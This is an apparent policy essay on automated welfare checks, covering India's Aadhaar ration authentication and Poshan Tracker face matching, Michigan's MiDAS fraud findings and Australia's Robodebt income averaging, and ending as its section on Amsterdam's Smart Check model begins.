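Aadhaar, the national identity system, stores people's fingerprints, iris scans and photographs under a 12-digit number. It has about 1.34 billion holders, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026). To use it for rations, a state links the Aadhaar numbers of a household's members to their ration card. At the shop, a member of the household presses a finger on a small machine, which sends the print to the Aadhaar authority. Software there compares it with the reference record and returns a yes or a no. The process combines biometric matching with plain automation, such as looking up which numbers belong to a card. It makes it harder to record sales to invented customers, but it can't protect a real customer who gives her fingerprint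 and then receives less food than she is owed.

### How a genuine person can fail

A household with no Aadhaar number linked to its ration card can't pass the check. The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, and found that 7 percent had no member with an Aadhaar number. These households were mainly elderly couples and widows living alone, according to a review of research on Aadhaar by the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar. By July 2026, states had linked 99.8 percent of ration cards (PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026)), which left about 400,000 unlinked.

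Fingerprints also wear down with age and manual work. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* reported that Sukra Oram, 82, could no longer pass the fingerprint check after her hands changed, and that she died without recovering her benefits. In Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed on the first attempt, but about 96 percent passed within four. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, only 68 percent would have passed within four attempts. Later attempts evidently went better, perhaps because people tried another finger. The remaining 4 percent probably include many of the same people every month.

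The machine may also have no connection. The parliamentary committee whose report PRS summarised found that connectivity was still poor, even though nearly all shops had machines that could work offline. In Rajasthan, 70 percent of the people whom shops refused because authentication failed had to come back the next day.

Most people who miss out on rations do so for reasons other than Aadhaar. In a large 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues cite, Aadhaar problems excluded 1.5 percent of people from rations and other problems excluded 3.2 percent. But this kind of survey can't show how many people would have been excluded without Aadhaar.

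### The Jharkhand experiment

The same three economists answered that question with an experiment, reported in Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. Jharkhand's government agreed to introduce the fingerprint machines in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Shops in 87 sub-districts began requiring authentication in the second half of 2016, while those in the other 45 continued without it for several months. The researchers asked roughly 3,800 households what they received and what it cost them to collect it. They then compared the answers with government records of the grain sent to shops.

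The fingerprint requirement alone did not detectably reduce leakage, the grain that the government sends out but households never receive. One likely explanation is that dealers were mostly giving real customers less grain than they were owed, which a fingerprint check can't prevent.

The value of the food that the average household received did not change detectably either, but the cost of collecting it, in time and travel, rose by about 7 rupees a month, or roughly a sixth. This was partly because people made more wasted trips. Drèze and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with people making 1.5 trips a month in villages where shops checked fingerprints online and 1.1 where shops worked offline.

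Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number before the experiment did worse, with their benefits falling by about 10 percent. Such a loss barely shows in an average. If a quarter of all households lost a tenth of their food and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by only 2.5 percent.

### When the state cut supplies to shops

In July 2017, Jharkhand began using the machines' transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Officials subtracted the recorded sales from past deliveries, assumed that the dealer still had the difference, and reduced the next delivery accordingly.

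Suppose a shop received 10 tonnes a month for ten months and recorded sales of 9 tonnes each month. On paper, the dealer still has 10 tonnes, so the state sends nothing. If he has already sold that grain without recording it, his shop is empty, and even a customer whose fingerprint matches gets no food.

Deliveries fell sharply. Most of the reduction was grain that would otherwise have leaked, but roughly a fifth to a third came out of what households received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. They attribute much of the harm to how the state managed the transition. The state could have written off the missing stock and held dealers responsible only for new deliveries. That would have forgiven past theft, but under the state's method the dealers' customers bore the loss.

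The evidence on this stage is weaker because the state changed its rule everywhere at once, so the researchers had to compare results before and after the change. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the study give the impression that experimental evidence shows fingerprint checks reduced leakage. They are right about the randomised comparison, which found no such reduction. But the later fall in leakage was large and followed directly from a policy that needed the machines' data, so the machines probably helped reduce corruption once the state acted on their records.

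### Why counts of deleted cards don't measure fraud

If a state sends out 100 rupees' worth less grain per household and households receive just as much as before, leakage has fallen by 100 rupees. If households receive 30 rupees' worth less, leakage has fallen by only 70 rupees, and people have lost 30 rupees' worth of food they were entitled to. Government accounts show the same saving of 100 rupees in both cases. The researchers in the Jharkhand study could distinguish between them because they also asked households what they received.

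Official claims usually lack this second measurement. The food ministry credited digital checks with eliminating 58 million "fake" ration cards, according to Northeast Herald's *Govt weeds out 5.8 cr fake ration cards through digital veification*. But a state can delete a card because the family never existed, has moved away, or could not link its Aadhaar number. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* describes people who had gone months without subsidised grain and did not know why.

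In *E-KYC Process* (2024), a reply to parliament from the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution, the minister said that electronic identity verification, or e-KYC, "does not lead to any marginalization". But in another reply, the same minister said the ministry had no data on ration cards cancelled because of e-KYC. The ministry has advised states to check each suspect card, including by visiting the household, before deleting it. Records of those visits would be much better evidence of whether e-KYC marginalizes people than the number of deletions would be.

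### Who could override a failed match

The usual fallback is a one-time password sent to the mobile phone linked to a person's Aadhaar number, but few ration recipients have a working phone with the right number linked. In Delhi's ration shops, password checks failed 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for fingerprints and 2 percent for iris scans, according to the Indian School of Business' *Aadhaar-enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi*.

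In October 2017, after activists alleged that a girl in Jharkhand had starved because her family's unlinked ration card was cancelled, the central government told states to serve people even when authentication failed. Dealers had to record each such case as an "exception", and states had to audit the exceptions every month to prevent misuse (Deccan Herald (2017)). These audits gave dealers a reason to refuse people whose authentication failed, because turning them away created no exception to inspect.

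Andhra Pradesh gave village revenue officers, who don't profit from the sale of grain, the power to override a failed match. In the state's Krishna district, 2 percent of beneficiaries said they had lost rations because of a technical failure, but researchers found that officials resolved these problems quickly. Krishna is the state's richest district, so poorer places might not do as well. Even so, an official outside the shop seems a better choice than the dealer, who could use an override to record invented customers again.

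National figures on overrides are hard to find, but West Bengal's dashboard suggests they are rare. By 18 February 2026, the West Bengal Food and Supplies Department (2026) had recorded 18,321,661 ration transactions that month, all but 2,786 of them authenticated through Aadhaar. At most about one transaction in 6,600 could therefore have been an override of a failed match. If 1 percent of visits had ended in a failed match and dealers had followed the 2017 instruction, there would have been over 180,000 exceptions. Either very few people fail every method, or many of those who do leave without food. The dashboard can't show which, because it doesn't count people who leave without making a transaction.

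The central government gave no number when asked in December 2024 how many times shops had denied rations over Aadhaar (Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution's *PDS Cardholders* (2024)). It repeated its advice that no genuine beneficiary should go without rations, but that advice applied only until the deadline for linking ration cards to Aadhaar at the end of that month.

Court challenges have sometimes worked. In a case from 2020, the Orissa High Court (2022) found that officials had misinterpreted the state's instructions on people without Aadhaar, depriving more than 2,000 people of their rations in a single block, an administrative area within a district. The court ordered a clear new instruction, which the state issued within days, about two years after the case began. The state also published the names and numbers of officers who would take complaints.

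Every state also has an online complaints system or a free telephone line, according to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution. The 2026 parliamentary committee still listed unresolved grievances among the system's recurring problems.

### Face checks for mothers and young children

India has since added face matching to a separate nutrition programme. Pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children can receive take-home rations from village childcare centres, known as anganwadi centres, where workers use a government app, the Poshan Tracker. The Ministry of Women and Child Development tested a face check in August 2024, made it available nationwide as an option that December, and required it from 1 July 2025. The day before, workers were told to reinstall the app, and the new version no longer let them bypass the check (Counterview (2025)).

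A woman first completes e-KYC using a password sent to her Aadhaar-linked phone, and the app compares her face with her Aadhaar photograph. The ministry says that she does this only once and that the app then matches her face each month when she collects her ration. For children under six, the app checks a parent's or guardian's face (News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries* (2025)).

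Modern face matching is a form of AI because it relies on models trained on large collections of photographs. It is unclear which model the app uses. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) reported that a researcher had found Google's ML Kit in the app. Google replied that ML Kit can't identify individuals, so another component presumably does the matching. The ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the app's accuracy on pregnant women.

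Such a test matters because pregnancy can change a woman's face, and the reference photograph may be years old. Preeti, a pregnant woman in Bihar, told Rizwan that she had missed four months of rations because of failed matches. She twice travelled four kilometres to update her photograph, and both times officials told her the server was down. She had her baby in December 2025, but her name was still missing from the system. Preeti did not know where to complain, and neither she nor other excluded women Rizwan met had heard of the ministry's helpline.

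In June 2026 the ministry reported that 97.87 percent of 43.7 million active eligible beneficiaries had completed e-KYC and face matching, leaving 932,322 who had not. The completion rate was 99.94 percent in Karnataka, 90.91 percent in Kerala and 74.99 percent in Arunachal Pradesh. Members of parliament had also asked how many people had their food delayed or denied, but the ministry did not tell them (South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026)).

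The rise in the matching rate also overstates the improvement, because fewer people were being counted. In August 2025 the rate was about 75 percent of 49.1 million eligible people. By June 2026 the number of people counted had fallen by 5.4 million. Some children will have grown too old for the programme, and the later figure counts only "active" beneficiaries. But workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted "100% FRS completion" (FRS is the face recognition system) and often instructed them to replace women who repeatedly failed the face check with women who could pass. If all 5.4 million people were still eligible and unmatched, the June rate would be about 87 percent. The true figure is probably between 87 and 98 percent.

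Rizwan's article overstates the problem when it says that nearly half of eligible beneficiaries were "locked out" at the end of 2025. It bases this on 27.9 million of 47.3 million having received rations through the face check, but that is 59 percent, not the 52.7 percent it gives. Some of the others may have received food without a scan, and some centres in Jharkhand had no food to give. The article's interviews with more than 15 workers in three states are good evidence of how the check excludes people, but they can't establish how many.

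Some workers informally override the app. Shyamla Devi, who runs a centre in Jharkhand, had to remove at least four children after their mothers' records failed, but she kept feeding them from the centre's small allocation. This may become harder, because one supervisor warned workers that the next month's supplies would depend on how many people passed the face check. A centre that feeds people without a match would then receive less food for everyone, as with Jharkhand's ration shops in 2017.

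In February 2026, an update let workers register pregnant and nursing women with other documents, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approved. According to Rizwan, these women must still pass the face check. The ministry also points to an offline mode for places without a signal and a way for a woman to nominate someone else to collect her ration. These help women who can't connect or travel, but not a woman who comes to the centre and whose face doesn't match.

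### The case for and against the checks

The government's best argument is that fraud also takes food from the poor. The law caps the number of people who can receive subsidised grain, so a duplicate or invented beneficiary may occupy a place that a hungry family needs. In 2026 the parliamentary committee counted 29.1 million suspect beneficiaries, including 3 million duplicates and 3.4 million people who had died. However, it also found that the national cap had room for about 7.9 million more people, who could be added without removing any names.

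Many beneficiaries support Aadhaar too. In the 2019 survey, 92 percent of beneficiaries were satisfied with it, as were 67 percent of those it had excluded from a service. In Rajasthan, 40 percent preferred the new ration system, mainly because they thought it prevented others from taking their share, while 12 percent preferred the old one. These answers are good evidence that people accept the system, but not that it is legitimate.

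Critics argue that the law grants the food without requiring a face scan. The economist Reetika Khera told Rizwan that there is no rigorous evidence of how much food is stolen from the nutrition programme, and called such technologies "snake oil for accountability". The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, says home visits or confirmation by neighbours could verify people instead (Scroll). Local officials and neighbours can be biased or bribed, but an anganwadi worker usually lives in the village she serves and knows the women who come to her. Because the ration is worth little on the open market, the cost rule would favour trusting her unless impostors were very common.

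Mansoor Ali Khan, one of the members of parliament who asked about denied food, has said he will ask again whether every eligible mother and child still gets the food when the check fails. The ministry could find out by tracing a random sample of 1,000 people from its August 2025 list, including any whom workers have since removed. If it reached nearly all of them, it could estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share of eligible people who went without the food.

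## Automated overpayment claims in Michigan and Australia

A benefit agency can reopen payments it made years ago and demand the money back. By then the recipient has usually spent it and may no longer have the payslips to show she was entitled to it. Michigan's unemployment agency automated such demands between 2013 and 2015, and Australia's welfare agency did so between 2015 and 2019 in a scheme known as Robodebt. Both agencies used plain automation, not AI, and treated wages earned over a long period as if people had earned them evenly.

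### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reasons to look for overpayments. By 2010, after the financial crisis, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and launched it in October 2013.

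The fullest description of MiDAS is in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a suit by people accused of fraud. Most of the detail is in a partial dissent by Judge Alice Batchelder, who read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, as courts must before a trial. The two judges in the majority disagreed with her about the law but shared her concerns about the system.

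An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with her wages for the quarter. In Batchelder's example, a woman receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would divide the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and attribute $100 to each, including the weeks in January when she had no job. Her benefits for January would then look improper and possibly fraudulent. Critics called this practice "income spreading".

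MiDAS next sent her a questionnaire, which said only that someone had raised a question about her eligibility. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and then why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question came with eight possible answers, and the result depended on which one she ticked:

- If she answered that she needed the money, or that someone else had filed or certified the claim for her, MiDAS found fraud.
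- If she answered that she had not yet been paid, had reported net pay, had misunderstood the rules or had thought her employer would report her earnings, MiDAS found an overpayment made by mistake.
- If she chose "Other", her case left the automated process.
- If the agency did not receive her reply within ten days of the mailing date, MiDAS found fraud.

None of the answers let her say that she was entitled to the benefits because she met the rules. Answering the first question by denying that she had lied made no difference. She could attach a statement and payslips, but the software ignored them unless she also chose "Other".

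The U.S. Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings were made because people had not replied to questionnaires from Michigan's unemployment agency. The questionnaires were easy to miss because MiDAS searched six years of past claims, and many of the people it flagged had stopped receiving benefits long before. The agency wrote to the last address it had or sent an email asking the person to check their online account. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and the agency never sent many others. The plaintiffs in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) alleged that many questionnaires went only to online accounts, with no separate letter or email.

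Silence under these conditions is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged people committed fraud, and 80 percent of the guilty and 60 percent of the innocent fail to reply. The agency would automatically find fraud in 620 cases, and 540 of those findings, about 87 percent, would be wrong. These rates are invented, but the agency had no good reason to expect nearly all innocent people to reply.

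### Penalties and the burden of proof

Michigan sent people the finding in three letters, none of which mentioned the others. One announced the fraud, another gave a reason for ineligibility, and the third demanded money. The penalty was 400 percent of the benefits in question, the highest in the country, when most states charged 10 to 15 percent. Interest accrued at 1 percent a month. Batchelder calculated that a person who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232.

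If the person did not protest within 30 days, the decision became final and the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages. State auditors found that more than 90 percent of calls to the number on the letters went unanswered. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

People who did reach a hearing often had nothing to prepare from, because MiDAS was not accessible there and the agency had no paper copies. At some point the agency began sending its reasons privately to the judges who heard the appeals. When some judges objected, the agency removed them from fraud cases. People in this position had a right to appeal but lacked the evidence they needed to contest the decision in practice.

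To establish fraud, an agency ordinarily has to show that the claimant worked in a particular week, failed to report what she earned, and meant to mislead. MiDAS inferred the work from averaged earnings and the intent from a ticked box or a missing reply. The manager who ran the project testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and probably fraud, before it sent the questionnaire. The claimant then had to prove that she had not been overpaid or committed fraud.

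To do so, she would have needed payslips or an employer's statement showing her wages week by week, perhaps from six years before, and a record of what she had reported to the agency. She would also have needed to know which weeks were in dispute, but the questionnaire did not make that clear. Payslips could not reveal an error inside the system. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem importing data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe.

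Sharon Moffett-Massey directed the agency from 2014 to January 2017. When the Department of Labor warned that automatic fraud findings violated due process and federal law, she replied that no federal rule prohibited them. Her legal adviser, Stephen Geskey, helped her make that argument, although he had privately advised her to remove the logic that turned answers into findings. The agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used automatic fraud findings, which it stopped making in August 2015.

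### How often the findings were wrong

The 93 percent figure comes from the first of two state reviews. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). News reports say that the agency did this review, but Batchelder attributes it to the state's Auditor General and notes that others have since questioned the figure.

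A larger review followed in 2017, covering the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed findings made by computer alone, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Unappealed findings that the computer referred to an investigator, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

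So the best estimate of the error rate for fully automatic findings is 85 percent. If the first sample was part of the 40,195, the state reversed only about 74 percent of the rest, which suggests the sample was not typical. Carr writes that the system's error rate "reached 93%", which is true of that sample but too high for the system as a whole.

A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. Even so, the fraud accusation would be false and the penalty indefensible. But this is the agency's own description of its mistakes, and its figures for the cases with an investigator are less favourable to it. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment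 Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72 percent of the reversals among those cases came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed.

The agency now reversed such findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which it said employers were often reluctant to do. This put the burden of proof back on the agency. The employers' reluctance also shows how hard that burden had been for claimants, who had to get the same records from former employers without the state's authority.

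The state reversed a smaller share of findings handled by investigators than of findings made by the computer alone, but that share was still 44 percent. The two groups contained different cases, so the difference does not show how much the investigators helped. An investigator who applied the agency's averaging rule would have made the same mistake.

The review also shows that appeals had corrected few errors. Appeals resolved 4,955 of these fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total. Among the other 93 percent, the state later reversed roughly 44,000 findings. Almost none of these errors would have come to light if the agency had waited for complaints.

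Michigan set out to refund $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR 2017). A refund does not undo all the harm of losing wages. Carr describes people who lost homes and cars, failed credit checks and went bankrupt.

### Bauserman and Cahoo

In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman that he had obtained benefits by fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but his case went to the hearing office and came back without a decision, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. On September 9 he sued on behalf of everyone in his position. Three weeks later the agency decided that he had been eligible, declared its earlier findings "null and void", and later returned his money.

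Teddy Broe, who joined the suit, had not seen the notices because they went to an online account he no longer used. The agency at first rejected his appeal as too late, but then reconsidered and returned his money as well.

Both men had their money back, so the remaining question was whether the state also owed them damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Ordinary benefit appeals were not adequate because they could correct a finding but not compensate anyone for having property taken without a fair hearing. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an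 older test for such claims and denied damages under it.

The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. The state estimated that about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused. The settlement covered only those who had paid, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023), so someone who fought a false accusation for two years but never paid or lost a refund received nothing.

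Patti Cahoo and three other women did worse in federal court. None had answered the questionnaire or appealed, because they had not received the agency's messages or had not understood them. Cahoo learned of her supposed $34,475 debt from her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let their case continue, saying that any reasonable official would know not to take people's benefits without notice or a hearing. By 2023, however, the court saw that the four had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and that months or years passed before the agency took any money. *Goldberg*, which requires a hearing before welfare payments stop, therefore did not clearly apply. Officials are immune from such suits unless earlier law made it clear that they were acting illegally, so the court ruled for Moffett-Massey and Geskey without deciding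 whether the notices were adequate. The majority nevertheless called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

Batchelder thought a jury should decide whether people who never saw a notice had received a real chance to respond. Her account better describes what happened to the plaintiffs, since a right to appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the decision. The majority answered in part that nobody had presented evidence that these two supervisors were responsible for how the agency delivered its notices or staffed its telephones.

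The trial court had also refused to let the women sue on behalf of others, because it would have had to determine whether each person had received notice. Each person therefore had to prove her own case, even though one set of rules had produced tens of thousands of findings. The four settled with two of the contractors in January 2024 (Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They received $180,000 in total, and the contractors denied responsibility (InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*).

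An earlier federal suit probably did more for future claimants. Under a settlement in early 2017, the agency stopped using income spreading and agreed to give people notice and a chance to respond before it tried to collect (Bridge Michigan). In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), the director of its parent agency said the settlement reflected reforms already under way and that the agency would "remain vigilant against fraud".

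The agency does have reason to watch for fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency later paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic, and that a 2023 audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Automation is much better used to check claims against death records than to infer a person's intent from her failure to respond.

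### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 and automated most of it the following year. Benefits for people out of work depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total that each employer had paid a person over a period, often a whole year. If that total did not match what the person had reported to Centrelink, and they did not supply better information, the department's software divided the total evenly across the fortnights in that period and recalculated their benefits.

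A simplified example shows how this creates a debt. Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight. The first A$100 of income in a fortnight has no effect, and every dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and has no income for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports this, receives 13 × A$550 = A$7,150, and owes nothing.

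Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, it becomes A$1,000 a fortnight, and her benefit on that income would be

550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100.

The software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. It would send her a debt notice for A$5,850, even though every figure she and her employer had reported was correct.

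Averaging can produce a false debt even for someone who receives benefits all year. Under the same rules, a casual worker who earns nothing in one fortnight and A$2,000 in the next is entitled to A$550 for the first and nothing for the second. Averaging assigns him earnings of A$1,000 and a benefit of A$100 in each fortnight, so he appears to owe A$350. If he instead earns nothing and then A$200, averaging overstates his entitlement by A$50 because it applies both fortnights' free allowances to his earnings. The method is reliable for people with steady earnings, but they are the least likely to move in and out of unemployment.

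According to the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, a class action over the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or almost A$2,000 each. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but an average could not show who they were or how much they owed. The department had no lawful basis for demanding money on that evidence alone.

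### Who had to find the payslips

Before Robodebt, when the department's staff saw a mismatch, they could use their legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Robodebt saved labour largely by leaving this work to recipients. They received a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income online, generally within 21 days. Those who did not reply, or who confirmed the annual figure without realising that the department would average it across the year, could end up with a debt based on that average.

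To disprove a debt, a person needed a payslip or bank record for each fortnight, sometimes going back to 2010. Someone with several casual jobs might need records from several employers, some of which had gone out of business. People who had moved might learn of the debt only when a collection agency called. As in Michigan, people with the most irregular work needed the most detailed records and had the most trouble getting them.

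The department argued that recipients had always had to report their income correctly, that its letters gave them a chance to explain any discrepancy, and that it had long used averaging when it lacked better information. The government also expected large savings from recovering overpayments. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the scheme's letters and its poor support for recipients, but accepted that the department could reasonably ask people to explain a mismatch.

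It was reasonable for the department to ask, because a mismatch between two databases is a good reason to look more closely, as it is when SAVE fails to confirm that a voter is a citizen. The department was wrong to treat an unanswered question as proof of a debt of a particular size. Under Australian social security law, it needed evidence that someone had actually been overpaid, and the fact that they couldn't find an old payslip was not evidence of that.

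### Why winning an appeal did not stop the scheme

People who received a Robodebt notice could ask the department to review the debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the debt aside. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaged income could not prove that a person owed anything. He told the department to obtain the person's actual fortnightly earnings or drop the debt. He reached the same conclusion in other cases that year.

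The department did not appeal these decisions. It complied with them for the people who had brought the cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not normally publish the decisions, so other people with debts based on averaging could not easily learn that it had already rejected the same argument.

If the department had appealed its defeats, the question would have moved to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were public, and perhaps to the Federal Court, whose ruling the department could not have confined to one person. The department prevented this by accepting its defeats. Even if it had lost 1,000 tribunal cases, it would have given up only about 0.2 percent of the debts while continuing to collect the rest.

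Pettit compares citizens to editors, whose possible objections make writers more careful with every article. In Australia, Carney sent back one overpayment claim after another, but the agency corrected only those claims.

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department recalculated it as zero, and the government argued that there was nothing left to decide. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on averaged income. About a week later, it agreed to orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, because there was no evidence that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

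An agency that faces thousands of similar challenges can choose which ones to fight. If it concedes the cases it expects to lose before they lead to a binding ruling, appellants may often win while an unlawful rule never changes. The remedy has to apply beyond the individual case. For example, the law could require an agency whose method is ruled unlawful either to appeal or to stop using that method and reopen similar decisions.

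### The Royal Commission and its aftermath

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being told they owed debts.

Holmes found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned as early as December 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not disclose that problem. She found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. She also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation,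 so his report had given the scheme some undeserved credibility. By her figures, Robodebt cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

This evidence led to further compensation. Under the class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021, the government had paid A$112 million on top of refunding and cancelling debts. That was less than A$300 for each person who had paid a debt, before legal costs. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission, arguing that its documents showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

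The Australian Public Service Commission announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the Department of Human Services, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Most had already left, so the commission could not punish them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Its inspector found that the commissioner had not sufficiently removed himself from that decision, although he knew one of the six. In February 2025, after an independent reconsideration, the agency said it would investigate them.

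Holmes also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they use automation, provide a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. A separate body would have the power to monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle, in November 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework a year later.

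Disclosing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, since any expert who saw the averaging formula could have built a counterexample in a few minutes. But disclosure would not by itself have made the department obey Carney. Australia addressed that problem more directly in October 2024, when it replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has a panel for cases that raise wider issues. An important ruling is now less likely to go unnoticed outside the case it decided, though it helps other people only if the agency applies it to their cases.

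### How the errors came to light

Michigan's unemployment agency made automatic fraud findings for 22 months. Claimants' advocates, reporters and a federal lawsuit filed in April 2015 put pressure on the agency, but the federal Department of Labor had more leverage because it oversaw the state's programme. The department began an investigation after learning of the automatic findings, and the agency stopped making them in August 2015. The agency said it stopped because it had discovered false findings, and denied that the federal investigation was the reason. An audit in April 2016 found that the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Most of the people it had already accused waited until 2016 or 2017 for a review.

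People inside the Australian government knew about the central error before the scheme began. Averaging continued for almost five years after the first legal warning, and for more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. Australia had no outside agency in the Department of Labor's position, and the Ombudsman relied on what officials told him. Averaging ended only when a court case threatened to produce a public ruling and the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that the method was unlawful.

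Compensation was slow in both places. Michigan's final settlement came more than ten years after MiDAS began, and Australia agreed to its second settlement ten years after Robodebt began. Michigan reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period, which produced a usable error rate for each kind of case. Australia cancelled or refunded the averaged debts because they had no legal basis, so it did not have to find out how many of those people had really been overpaid.

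Either agency could have tested its method before sending any letters. For 400 past claims, it could have obtained weekly or fortnightly payroll records from employers and compared the true debts with the averaged ones. A false-debt rate near Michigan's would have been obvious after the first few dozen claims.

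## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare fraud model

Amsterdam, unlike Michigan and Australia, tested its method before relying on it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. The city asked benefit recipients for advice, checked the model for bias, published a description of it and gave the code to journalists. It ran the model on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it.

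The Netherlands had already had two bad experiences with such systems. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, which combined government records to flag people for possible fraud, because the system was too opaque to justify intruding on their privacy. The national government also wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, which Amnesty International (2023) attributes partly to a discriminatory algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

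### What the model scored

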